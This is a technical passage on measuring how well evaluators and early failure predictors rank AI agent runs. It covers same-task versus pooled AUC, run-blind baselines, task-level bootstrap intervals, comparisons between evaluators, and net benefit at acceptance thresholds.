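Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied tool-using agents in public collections of repeated runs, holding both the agent and the task fixed. They mainly asked whether a program can predict, during a run, that the run will fail.

| Source of the runs | Models | Tasks | Runs | Groups with both outcomes | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 Llama-3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
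| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | 40.6% | 0.068% |

In every collection in the table, more than 99.93% of the success-failure pairs compare runs from different groups. LiveClawBench covers ten domains, and the others cover coding. On tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated customer service requests, *w* was similarly small, between 0.02% and 0.16%.

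They first scored each SWE-agent run by how often its group failed, without looking at what the agent did. This "difficulty oracle" had a pooled AUC of 0.945 and a same-task AUC of 0.500. They then trained predictors on the first few turns of each run, using features such as message length, error words and repeated actions. (These scores predict failure, so here the failed run should score higher.)

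| Turns the predictor saw | Runs | Pooled AUC | Same-task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The same-task column shows that the first two turns reveal almost nothing about how a run will end, and that useful information appears gradually. The pooled column alone would suggest that two turns already reveal a fair amount. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, same-task AUC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so short runs dropping out of the later rows cannot fully explain the rise.

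The SWE-rebench runs gave a much flatter result. Between two and twenty turns, same-task AUC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 while pooled AUC was about 0.67.

The stronger agent in SWE-rebench may explain part of the difference. Across the 17 LiveClawBench models, same-task AUC tended to be lower for more capable models (correlation −0.66), at 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. On SWE-agent runs after ten turns, it was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. The models differ in other ways, so these results don't prove that capability is the cause, but they fit the earlier finding that strong coding agents' failures score much closer to their successes than weak agents' failures do.

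### Which of these results apply to end-of-run evaluators

Most of the predictors in the study saw only part of a run, so their low same-task AUCs do not apply to a language model that checks a completed run against a rubric. Such an evaluator can see the final code or answer, which may contain most of the evidence. The study has a few figures for complete runs. Simple features reached a same-task AUC of 0.656 on the Latent Programming Horizons runs, and EarlyEval, a released failure predictor, stayed below 0.58 on SWE-rebench. But simple features such as error-word counts don't check whether a fix is correct, and EarlyEval was designed for early prediction.

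The values of *w* do carry over, because they depend only on the reference outcomes. Even with an excellent end-of-run evaluator, nearly all the pairs used to compute a pooled AUC here would compare runs from different groups.

There is also a lot of variation between runs for such an evaluator to detect. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) examined two Llama models that had each attempted 522 coding tasks at least four times. Differences between tasks accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same task accounted for 42%.

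### When same-task ranking pays off

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also asked how good a monitor must be for stopping runs early to be worthwhile. They replayed recorded Laguna-XS.2 runs on 250 tasks under a fixed token budget and counted the tasks solved. Their starting policy used another model's results to choose the next task. They then added simulated monitors, each with a chosen same-task AUC, that could stop a run after five turns.

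With a budget of 10 million tokens, stopping runs began to help when the monitor's same-task AUC reached about 0.84. With 5 million, the AUC had to reach about 0.93. The real early monitors had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.55. When the simulated monitors made more of their mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. These thresholds apply to this replay and to stopping after five turns, not to evaluators in general.

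In the same experiments, information about difficulty helped in choosing which tasks to attempt. With 2 million tokens and a Qwen agent, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token solved 162 of 500 tasks, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. The estimates of token use came from the agent's own recorded runs, so a developer without such runs would do less well. A predictor with a high pooled AUC and a same-task AUC of 0.5 can therefore help a developer allocate tokens among tasks, even though it can't help them decide whether to abandon a particular run.

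### Why the agent has to stay fixed too

Many public datasets contain one attempt by each of several agents at each task. Comparing those attempts within each task removes differences in difficulty, but the resulting same-task AUC still reflects differences in ability between agents.

Shi and Assunção measured how much this matters, using one run by each of seven models on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They compared predictors that use the contents of a run with two scores that don't. The difficulty score was the share of 16 other models that failed the task, and the model score was how often the model that produced the run failed other tasks.

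| Score | Pooled AUC | AUC within a task, across models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Identity of the model | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| Text of the last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 |
| Text of the whole run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 |

Within a task, predicting success only from which model produced the run gave an AUC of 0.724, higher than either predictor that read the run. To check whether the predictors were mostly recognising the models, Shi and Assunção divided the pairs by which model had failed. The predictors' AUC was between 0.68 and 0.69 when the weaker model had failed, but about 0.42 when the stronger model had. If the predictors had been using real evidence about the run, both values should have been above 0.5.

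This affects how to read the average within-task AUC of 0.826 that Gerek and colleagues reported for their coding checklists. Differences in task difficulty could not have raised that figure, but it could have been higher because the checklists favoured the style of the stronger systems among the fifteen agent systems. The result doesn't show how well the checklists would rank fifteen attempts by one system.

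### When pooling makes a good evaluator look bad

Pooling can also lower AUC. Suppose an evaluator scores two runs of task A and two runs of task B:

| Task | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 95 | 85 |

In both tasks, the success scores above the failure, so the same-task AUC is 1. Pooling the tasks gives four success-failure pairs, and in one of them the success on task A (60) scores below the failure on task B (85), so the pooled AUC is 3/4 = 0.75. The pooled AUC is lower only because the evaluator grades task A more strictly than task B.

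This can easily happen when each task has its own rubric, because ten demanding criteria will produce lower scores than ten easy ones, even for work of the same quality.

The pooled AUC falls much further if the rubric is stricter on the easier task. If successes and failures on django-10914 get the scores from task A, and those on django-10973 get the scores from task B, the evaluator still scores every success above every failure on the same task, so all 18 same-task pairs are wins. But the 81 pairs that match a success on django-10914 with a failure on django-10973 are now losses, and the pooled AUC falls to 0.19.

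Medical statisticians have dealt with both problems. Janes and Pepe (2009), in *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy*, proposed the *covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, which measures how well a test separates patients from healthy people who share a characteristic with them, such as age. An earlier version, *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (2006), gives the example of prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein used to screen for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older, and older men tend to have higher levels of the protein even without cancer. The pooled ROC curve therefore overstates how well the protein separates men with cancer from men of the same age without it. Pooling understates accuracy when several radiologists rate scans and use the rating scale differently.

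Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, show both effects with one simulated test at two medical centres. The test was equally accurate at both, but healthy people tended to have higher results at the second centre. When 36% of people at the first centre and 83% at the second had the disease, the ROC curve for the pooled data was too high. When half the people at each centre had the disease, it was too low.

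For agent runs, the task takes the place of the centre. Pooling runs across tasks raises AUC when tasks with high scores also have high success rates, as with the constant scores for the two Django tasks. It lowers AUC when scores differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to the success rate. A real benchmark can have both effects, so the pooled AUC is not enough to work out the same-task AUC.

### Which AUC answers which question

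Same-task AUC is the right figure when someone will use the evaluator to choose among several attempts by one agent at one task. Whether the evaluator is stricter on some tasks than others, or can recognise a hard task, doesn't matter for that choice. Same-task AUC also suits a developer who wants to know whether the evaluator responds to the work itself.

Pooled AUC is more relevant when one threshold will apply to runs of many tasks, for example when filtering runs for training data or choosing which runs a person should review. In these cases, recognising hard tasks improves the selection, while uneven strictness across tasks makes it worse. But the tester should check which runs pass, because a filter that works mainly by recognising easy tasks will fill a training set with them and miss good runs on the hard ones.

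Both the pooled and same-task AUC are worth reporting when the runs allow it. A high pooled AUC with a same-task AUC near 0.5 suggests that the evaluator's scores mostly reflect how hard the task was or which agent attempted it. A pooled AUC near 0.5 with a high same-task AUC suggests that the evaluator is stricter on some tasks than others, which a separate threshold for each task might fix.

### Computing same-task AUC

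The calculation uses the same pair count as before:

1. Put all the runs by one agent at one task in a group. The same model with different tools or prompts counts as a different agent.
2. Set aside the groups in which every run succeeded or every run failed.
3. In each remaining group, count the pairs in which the success scores higher and add half of the ties.
4. Add up these counts over all groups and divide by the total number of pairs inside the groups.

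Groups with only one outcome drop out because they contain no success-failure pairs. Giving them an AUC of 0.5 would wrongly pull the average towards chance.

Step 4 gives every pair equal weight, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do, so groups with a more even split between successes and failures count more. A group with five successes and five failures has 25 pairs, while one with nine successes and one failure has nine. The following example shows how much the weighting can matter.

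| Group | Successes | Failures | Pairs | Wins | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | none |

Weighting each group's AUC by its number of pairs gives 32/43 = 0.744. A plain average of the three groups' AUCs gives 0.830. Weighting each group by its number of successes, as in the adjusted AUC of Janes and colleagues, gives 0.859. All three are reasonable, but only the first fits the formula that links same-task AUC to pooled AUC. The tester should choose one in advance and say which one it is.

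An average can also hide large differences between tasks. When Bulut trained a separate predictor for each of the 22 problems, most of the signal came from three of them, where predictors using the first four tokens had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of those three, the correct solutions were four to six times as long as the incorrect ones. Listing the AUC for each group, or at least for the largest groups, will reveal such cases.

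Same-task AUC describes an evaluator only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. How many of these appear depends on the number of attempts. If an agent's chance of success on a task is *q*, the chance that *r* attempts include both outcomes is

1 − *q*^*r* − (1 − *q*)^*r*

If the agent succeeds on a task with probability *q* = 0.1, the chance of getting both a success and a failure is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten. For *q* = 0.5, it is 75% with three attempts and over 99% with ten. With three attempts per task, most of the hard tasks on which the agent occasionally succeeds will therefore have no successful run.

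Label errors distort a same-task AUC more than a pooled one. Suppose an agent solves a task every time, but unreliable tests fail 2% of good runs at random. Over ten attempts, there is an 18% chance that the labels include both successes and failures. Every success-failure pair then compares two good runs, which no evaluator could rank better than chance. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how wrong labels affected their own results and concluded that too few labels were wrong to hide a same-task AUC near 0.60. Someone with less reliable tests might rerun a sample of them on unchanged results to see how often the verdict changes.

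### The baseline to report beside the result

A pooled AUC should be compared with a *run-blind baseline*, the AUC of a score based on the task and the agent without using anything from the run. The most informative version combines the task's difficulty, estimated from other agents' results, with the agent's success rate on other tasks. In Shi and Assunção's data, this baseline had a pooled AUC of 0.929, so an evaluator with a pooled AUC of 0.90 on the same runs would do worse than a score that ignores the run.

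When a task has no results from other agents, a tester can give the evaluator's model only the task description and the agent's name and ask for a probability of success. These estimates also show how much of the evaluator's AUC could come from its model recognising task difficulty.

Any score that ignores the run itself has a same-task AUC of exactly 0.5, so 0.5 is the baseline. The same-task AUC of a simple measure, such as run length, is still worth calculating. On the Laguna-XS.2 runs, length at the early checkpoints predicted failure better than the model's internal activations in the pooled comparison, but its same-task AUC was only about 0.50.

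Estimating difficulty from the same runs that the evaluator scores can leak labels into the baseline, because a run's own outcome may count towards its group's success rate. With one attempt per group, the success rate is the label itself, so the baseline has an AUC of 1.

Leaving the run out avoids this but creates a different error. The django-10914 group has nine successes and one failure. Each success scores 8/9, because eight of the other nine runs succeeded, while the failure scores 1, because all nine of the others did. The failure therefore scores above every success. The same happens in every group with both outcomes, so the same-task AUC of this score is always 0, as Bulut points out. For the two Django tasks, the pooled AUC is 0.81 with the run left out and 0.90 with it included. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues leave the run out for the pooled baseline and use the group's ordinary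 success rate for the same-task baseline. Using results from other agents, as Shi and Assunção did, avoids both problems.

Same-task AUC can't be calculated when there is only one attempt per agent and task. The tester can instead check whether adding the evaluator's score to the baseline improves predictions on tasks not used to fit the combination. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this for LiveClawBench using simple features of the complete run. The failure rate of the group's other runs had a pooled AUC of 0.894, the features alone had 0.726, and both together had 0.923. In Shi and Assunção's data, adding a predictor based on the first 20 steps changed the AUC by −0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.003 to 0.000.

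An evaluator that adds little to the baseline may still be good at choosing between attempts. Janes and Pepe note that a test can add little to what is already known and still separate cases well within each group, or add a lot and separate them poorly. For the Django tasks, a score that broke all 18 ties correctly would raise the baseline's pooled AUC from 0.90 to 0.99. With hundreds of tasks, the gain would be negligible even if the evaluator ranked every success above every failure within its group. A tester who wants to use an evaluator to choose between attempts therefore needs repeated runs of the same tasks.

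## Putting an interval on AUC and comparing evaluators

The AUC from one set of runs would differ somewhat on another set, even with the same agents and evaluator and similar tasks. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this variation. The AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval, meaning about 95% of intervals made this way contain the true AUC.

### A standard error from three numbers

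Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that needs only the AUC, *A*, and the numbers of successes and failures, *m* and *n*. (They wrote it for radiologists, so their two groups were abnormal and normal scans.)

SE = √( [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*m* × *n*) )

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random successes both score above one random failure, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random success scores above two random failures. If all the pairs were independent, *A*(1 − *A*) would be the only term in the square brackets. The other two terms are there because pairs share runs, so a single success with an unusually low score can put hundreds of pairs in the wrong order.

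A tester can count *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ from the scores or use a shortcut:

*Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*)

The shortcut is exact when the scores follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions hardly changed the standard error.

For the spatial biology benchmark, *A* is 0.79, *m* is about 47 and *n* is about 723.

1. *A*² is 0.6241, *Q*₁ is 0.79/1.21 = 0.6529 and *Q*₂ is 1.2482/1.79 = 0.6973.
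2. The three terms in the brackets are 0.166, 46 × 0.0288 = 1.32 and 722 × 0.0732 = 52.86, which add up to 54.35.
3. Dividing by 47 × 723 = 33,981 gives 0.0016, and the square root is 0.040.

The 95% interval is therefore 0.71 to 0.87, close to the published bootstrap interval of 0.70 to 0.88. Treating the 33,981 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.002, which is 18 times too small. The pairs contain only as much information as about 104 independent pairs (0.166/0.0016).

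The symmetric interval fails when the set is small or the AUC is close to 1. Hanley and McNeil's rule of thumb requires the equivalent of at least five independent pairs in the wrong order. The spatial runs have about 22. In the ten-run example, the 24 pairs are equivalent to only 6.4 independent ones, of which about 1.5 are in the wrong order. The standard error is 0.166, and the symmetric interval runs from 0.45 to 1.10, even though AUC cannot exceed 1. Calculating the interval on the log-odds, log(*A*/(1 − *A*)), keeps it between 0 and 1. The standard error of the log-odds is SE/(*A*(1 − *A*)), and converting the ends of the interval back to AUC gives 0.35 to 0.95, which is too wide to show much about the evaluator.

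### The rarer outcome sets the precision

The spatial benchmark has 770 scored runs, but the precision of its AUC estimate depends almost entirely on the 47 successes. The table holds the AUC at 0.79 and varies the numbers of runs.

| Successes | Failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 235 | 0.041 |
| 47 | 723 | 0.040 |
| 47 | unlimited | 0.039 |
| 94 | 723 | 0.029 |
| 385 | 385 | 0.016 |

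An even split of the same 770 runs, with 385 successes and 385 failures, would give a standard error less than half as large. Extra failures barely improve precision once they far outnumber the successes. A tester with a limited budget could have scored all 47 successes and a random 235 of the failures, just over a third of the runs, and lost almost no precision. On an easy benchmark, where failures are rare, the number of failures limits precision instead.

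### Why runs of one task are not independent

Copying every run in the spatial benchmark ten times would leave the AUC at 0.79, but the standard error from the formula would fall to 0.013, even though the copies add no information. Repeated attempts at one task are often close to exact copies.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the outcomes of attempts at the same task were in 147,002 coding runs, covering four combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. It used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way and about 0 if knowing the task doesn't help predict the outcome. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.82.

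If each task has *k* runs whose outcomes have an intraclass correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the success rate is about 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ* times what independent runs would give. With ten runs per task and a *ρ* of 0.8, the factor is 8.2, so 1,000 runs across 100 tasks estimate the success rate about as precisely as 122 independent runs.

An evaluator's mistakes can cluster by task too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that 14 language-model evaluators accepted an average of 12.4% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved.

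In the spatial benchmark, accounting for clustering by task made the interval for a correlation about four times as wide. Diks and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between rubric scores and the replicate pass rate. Resampling whole tasks gave an interval of 0.07 to 0.57, whereas treating the 692 runs as independent would have given about 0.29 to 0.42. They did not label their AUC interval as clustered by task, and it is close to what the formula gives for independent runs, so it may well be too narrow.

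### The bootstrap by task

A *bootstrap* estimates how much a statistic varies by recalculating it on many random resamples of the data. To respect the clustering, the tester resamples tasks instead of runs:

1. List the tasks in the set. Call their number *K*.
2. Draw *K* tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. For each task drawn, take all its runs, with their scores and labels. If a task appears twice, include its runs twice.
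4. Calculate the AUC of this resample exactly as for the original set. For same-task AUC, treat each copy of a task as a separate task.
5. If the resample has no successes or no failures, it has no AUC. Discard it, draw again, and count how often this happens.
6. Continue until there are at least 1,000 AUCs, then sort them. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, and the standard deviation of the AUCs is the standard error.

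Entering an AUC of 0.5 for a resample without successes would wrongly pull the interval towards chance. If only two of 24 tasks have any successes, 12% of resamples will have none. With five such tasks, 0.4% will. If a tester has to discard more than a few per cent of resamples, the set has too few solved tasks for a reliable interval.

A bootstrap interval can be unreliable even when few resamples are discarded. The 47 spatial successes come from 27 combinations of agent and task, and no agent solved more than five of the 24 tasks. If the agents mostly solved the same tasks, as seems likely, the successes all come from a handful of tasks. The bootstrap can only resample those few, so its interval will tend to be too narrow. It helps to report the number of tasks with at least one success alongside the number of successes.

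Tasks can also be related to each other. Srinivasan and colleagues resampled whole code repositories for pooled AUC and single tasks for same-task AUC. The 24 spatial tasks come from only four studies, which are too few to resample, and a bootstrap by task would ignore what tasks from the same study have in common. Resampling tasks also keeps the agents fixed, so the interval doesn't cover the risk that the evaluator does worse on a new agent.

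With one run per task, the bootstrap by task and the formula should give similar intervals. Bouchard and Chauhan scored one run per task, and their intervals had a median half-width of 0.10 where the rarer outcome had at least 20 runs. For one score with an AUC of 0.72 on 42 successes and 72 failures, their bootstrap gave a half-width of 0.09, and the formula gives 0.10.

### Comparing two evaluators on the same runs

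Two evaluators that score the same runs share much of their luck. If the set happens to contain several successes that look like failures, both AUCs will be low. The standard error of the difference takes this into account:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors of the two AUCs. If both standard errors are 0.04 and *r* is 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.025. Treating the AUCs as independent would wrongly give 0.057. Suppose the AUCs are 0.79 and 0.85. Their separate intervals, 0.71 to 0.87 and 0.77 to 0.93, overlap heavily, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.11 and excludes zero.

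The tester still needs a value for *r*. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), gives a table for finding it from the correlations between the two sets of ratings, assuming normal distributions. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced a method that doesn't need that assumption and is now the usual choice. It calculates the share of failures scored below each success and the share of successes scored above each failure, counting ties as one half.

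The ten-run example shows the steps. The first evaluator gives the original scores and has an AUC of 0.771. The second is the one that favours a confident style. It raises the scores of two failures from 60 and 50 to 85 and 75, and its AUC is 0.646.

| Run (original score) | Share, first evaluator | Share, second evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 90 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 0 |
| Success, 80 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 0.167 |
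| Success, 70 | 4.5/6 | 2.5/6 | 0.333 |
| Success, 40 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 0 |
| Failure, 75 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0 |
| Failure, 70 | 2.5/4 | 2.5/4 | 0 |
| Failure, 60 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Failure, 50 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 0.25 |
| Failure, 30 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0 |
| Failure, 20 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0 |

The differences average 0.125 among both the successes and the failures, which is the difference between the two AUCs. Their sample variance is 0.0255 among the four successes and 0.0438 among the six failures. The variance of the AUC difference is 0.0255/4 + 0.0438/6 = 0.0137, so its standard error is 0.117. Treating the two AUCs as independent would give a standard error of 0.269. Ten runs are too few for the normal approximation, but the calculation is the same for a thousand runs.

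DeLong's method also gives a standard error for a single AUC, and it is the default in Stata's *roctab*, with Hanley and McNeil's formula as an option. Both methods assume independent runs. With several runs per task, the tester should bootstrap by task instead, calculating both evaluators' AUCs on each resample and recording the difference. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those differences give a 95% interval. Drawing separate resamples for the two evaluators would lose the benefit of pairing.

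That benefit depends on how similar the evaluators are. Two prompts for the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes. On airline tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan compared an agent's stated confidence in its run with how often it chose the same kinds of action when it repeated the task. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.703 and consistency had an AUC of 0.819. The paired interval for the difference ran from −0.059 to 0.293. Its half-width was 0.18, only slightly less than the 0.19 expected if the AUCs were independent.

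A tester can compare an evaluator with a run-blind baseline in the same way, by calculating both AUCs on each resample.

### Choosing the best of many evaluators

Testers often try many prompts or judge models and keep the one with the highest AUC. On average, that AUC overestimates how well the chosen evaluator would do on new runs, because picking the highest favours evaluators that scored well by chance.

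The table shows the size of the effect when every prompt has a true AUC of 0.79 and each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.04. The average excess is 0.04 × √(1 − *r*) times the expected maximum of as many standard normal values as there are prompts.

| Prompts tried | Winner's average AUC, *r* = 0.8 | Winner's average AUC, *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| 5 | 0.811 | 0.837 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.852 |
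| 20 | 0.823 | 0.865 |
| 100 | 0.835 | 0.890 |

Every gain in this table is due to luck. If the prompts really differ, the winner may be a good choice, but its measured AUC is still likely to be too high. An ordinary interval around the winner's AUC doesn't correct this, because it is calculated as if the tester had chosen the winner in advance.

Comparisons between families of methods have the same problem. For each model, Bouchard and Chauhan chose the best of six consistency measures and the best of two self-assessment scores by their AUCs on the airline tasks, then kept those choices fixed while resampling. The chosen consistency measure had the higher AUC for all five models, though only one difference was clearly above zero. With six candidates instead of two, the consistency family had more chances to get a high AUC by luck.

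The remedy is to set some tasks aside before any tuning:

1. Divide the tasks at random into a selection part and a final part, making sure that both contain tasks with successes. Keep all runs of a task in the same part, because an evaluator tuned on one attempt has already met the task.
2. Use only the selection part to choose the prompt, the model, the scale, the rule for combining scores and the direction of the score.
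3. Score the final part once with the chosen evaluator and report that AUC with its interval.

Tasks from one repository or study should all go into the same part if they resemble each other. Srinivasan and colleagues did this with repositories when they trained and tested their predictors. If the tester changes the prompt after seeing the final result, the final part has become selection data, and the next check needs new tasks.

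Holding out tasks makes the AUC estimate less precise. If a third of the spatial runs went into the final part, it would have about 16 successes and 241 failures, and the standard error would rise from 0.040 to 0.069. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The tester divides the tasks into, say, five parts, runs the whole selection on four of them, measures the winning prompt on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Calculating AUC within each part and averaging the results is safer than pooling the scores, because the same score may mean different things under different winning prompts. The average describes the selection procedure as a whole, which may pick a different prompt each time.

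Testing many evaluators for significance makes it more likely that a useless one passes by chance. If 15 useless evaluators are each tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 54%. *Holm's adjustment* limits this chance by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* used permutation tests within tasks to check whether each of 15 evaluators had error rates that differed between agents. Nine results were significant before Holm's adjustment and five after it, and a version that allowed for clustering found four.

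### When a result is not significant

When an AUC is not significantly above 0.5, the evaluator may be at chance, or the set may be too small to tell. Bouchard and Chauhan resampled an agent's next action at each step of 50 airline runs and used the agreement as a score. The AUC was 0.588, with 12 successes and 38 failures, and they called the test underpowered. By the formula, the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.78, so the score could be worthless or quite good.

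To test against chance, the tester needs the standard error that the AUC would have if its true value were 0.5. GraphPad's Prism software calculates its p-value in this way. At an AUC of 0.5, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are both 1/3, and Hanley and McNeil's formula reduces to

SE at chance = √( (*m* + *n* + 1) / (12 × *m* × *n*) )

Here this gives 0.097, so 0.588 is only 0.9 standard errors above chance.

The same formula gives the smallest effect that a set can reliably detect. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 0.5. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true AUC has to be about 2.8 standard errors from 0.5 (1.96 + 0.84).

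| Successes | Failures | SE at chance | Smallest AUC detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38 | 0.097 | 0.77 |
| 47 | 723 | 0.043 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.61 |
| 385 | 385 | 0.021 | 0.56 |

These values assume independent runs. If there are several runs per task, 2.8 times the standard error from the bootstrap by task is a more realistic estimate of the smallest detectable distance from 0.5. For two evaluators, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference in AUC. In the earlier example, this is 0.07 with pairing and 0.16 without it.

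A tester can also do this calculation before collecting any runs. Hanley and McNeil list how many runs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two AUCs with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Telling an AUC of 0.70 from one of 0.80 takes 158 successes and 158 failures for each evaluator, and telling 0.80 from 0.90 takes 110 of each. These numbers apply when each evaluator scores a different set of runs, so a paired comparison usually needs fewer.

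Showing that an evaluator is close to chance requires an *equivalence test*. The tester chooses a range of AUCs too close to 0.5 to matter, then checks whether the whole 90% interval lies inside it. This is the same as two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Srinivasan and colleagues used a range of 0.45 to 0.55 and a stricter one of 0.47 to 0.53. They trained a small language model to predict failure from the first 20,000 tokens of a run. Its same-task AUC over 32,406 attempts was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.51, which lies inside both ranges. This is good evidence that the model could hardly rank attempts at the same task at that point in a run.

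An evaluator can almost never pass such a test on a small set. Even if its true AUC is exactly 0.5, the set needs about 570 successes and 570 failures, all independent, to give an 80% chance that the whole interval falls between 0.45 and 0.55.

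## Deciding what the evaluator may be used for

AUC gives every success-failure pair the same weight. Most uses of an evaluator depend far more on some pairs than on others, and some uses also depend on things that AUC doesn't measure. The table lists the main uses and what a tester should measure for each in addition to AUC.

| Use | What it depends on | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting runs above a threshold | The errors at that threshold and what they cost | True and false positive rates, net benefit |
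| Estimating a pass rate | Error rates that stay the same on the new runs | A corrected pass rate with an interval |
| Best-of-n selection | The top of the ranking within each task | The success rate of the selected runs |
| Reward in training | The order of all attempts at a task, including attempts that appear only during training | Same-task AUC, repeated as training goes on |
| Scoring tasks with no reference outcome | Whether the evaluator works as well on those tasks | AUC on a sample that people have labelled |

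Stopping runs early is a separate use with a high bar, a same-task AUC of 0.84 to 0.93 in the replay experiments described earlier.

### Two evaluators with an AUC of 0.90

Suppose evaluators X and Y each score ten successes and ten failures. X scores one failure above every success and the other nine below every success. Y scores one success below every failure and the other nine above every failure. Each evaluator gets 10 of the 100 success-failure pairs wrong, so both have an AUC of 0.90.

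A software team wants to merge code changes automatically, but only if no failed change gets through. With X, one failure scores higher than every success, so a threshold high enough to exclude it would leave the team with nothing to accept. With Y, the team can accept nine of the ten successes. If the team instead wants to discard failed changes without losing any good ones, X is the better choice because the team can discard nine of the ten failures with X and none with Y.

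### Accepting runs above a threshold

*Partial AUC* is the area under the ROC curve over a chosen range of false positive rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate over that range. For false positive rates from 0 to 0.1, this average is 0 for X and 0.9 for Y, while random scores would give 0.05. It is also the share of pairs in which the success scores higher, when every success is paired with every failure in the top-scoring tenth of failures.

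The range of false positive rates can decide which evaluator looks better. Between 0.1 and 1, the average true positive rate is 1 for X and 0.9 for Y. A tester should therefore choose the range based on the evaluator's intended use, before looking at the curves.

*Net benefit* takes the costs of errors into account directly. Let *w* be the cost of accepting a failure divided by the gain from accepting a success. For *N* runs,

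net benefit = (successes accepted − *w* × failures accepted) / *N*

If accepting a good change saves an hour of review and accepting a bad one causes four hours of repairs, *w* is 4. The best threshold for X accepts the top failure and all ten successes, for a net benefit of (10 − 4)/20 = 0.30. The best threshold for Y accepts nine successes and no failures, for a net benefit of 0.45. If *w* is 0.5, X is slightly better, with a net benefit of 0.475 compared with 0.45 for Y. The two are equal when *w* is 1.

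For comparison, accepting nothing has a net benefit of 0, and accepting everything has a net benefit of −1.5 at a *w* of 4. An evaluator is useful as a gate at that *w* only if its net benefit is higher than both.

Like precision, net benefit depends on the base rate, *p*. It equals *p* × TPR − *w* × (1 − *p*) × FPR. At a base rate of 5.9%, X is better than Y only if the harm from accepting a failure is less than about a sixteenth of the benefit from accepting a success.

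A threshold that let no failures through in a test may still let some through later. If none of *n* independent failures pass a threshold that the tester fixed beforehand, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is roughly 3/*n*. The limit is about 1% with 300 failures, but with ten the exact limit is 26%.

### The dispute over AUC and error costs

Calculating net benefit requires knowing how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, and testers often don't know this. AUC can be computed without that ratio because it averages over every threshold, but Hand (2009) objected in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUC weights errors differently for each classifier.

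Hand's argument assumes that users always pick the threshold with the lowest total cost. Each cost ratio then determines a threshold, so when AUC averages over thresholds, it also averages over cost ratios. The weight on each ratio depends on how the classifier's scores are distributed. AUC might therefore give most weight to high costs of accepting a failure when it measures one evaluator, and to low costs when it measures another. But the cost of merging a broken change is the same whichever evaluator the team uses. Hand concluded that AUC is not a coherent way to compare classifiers.

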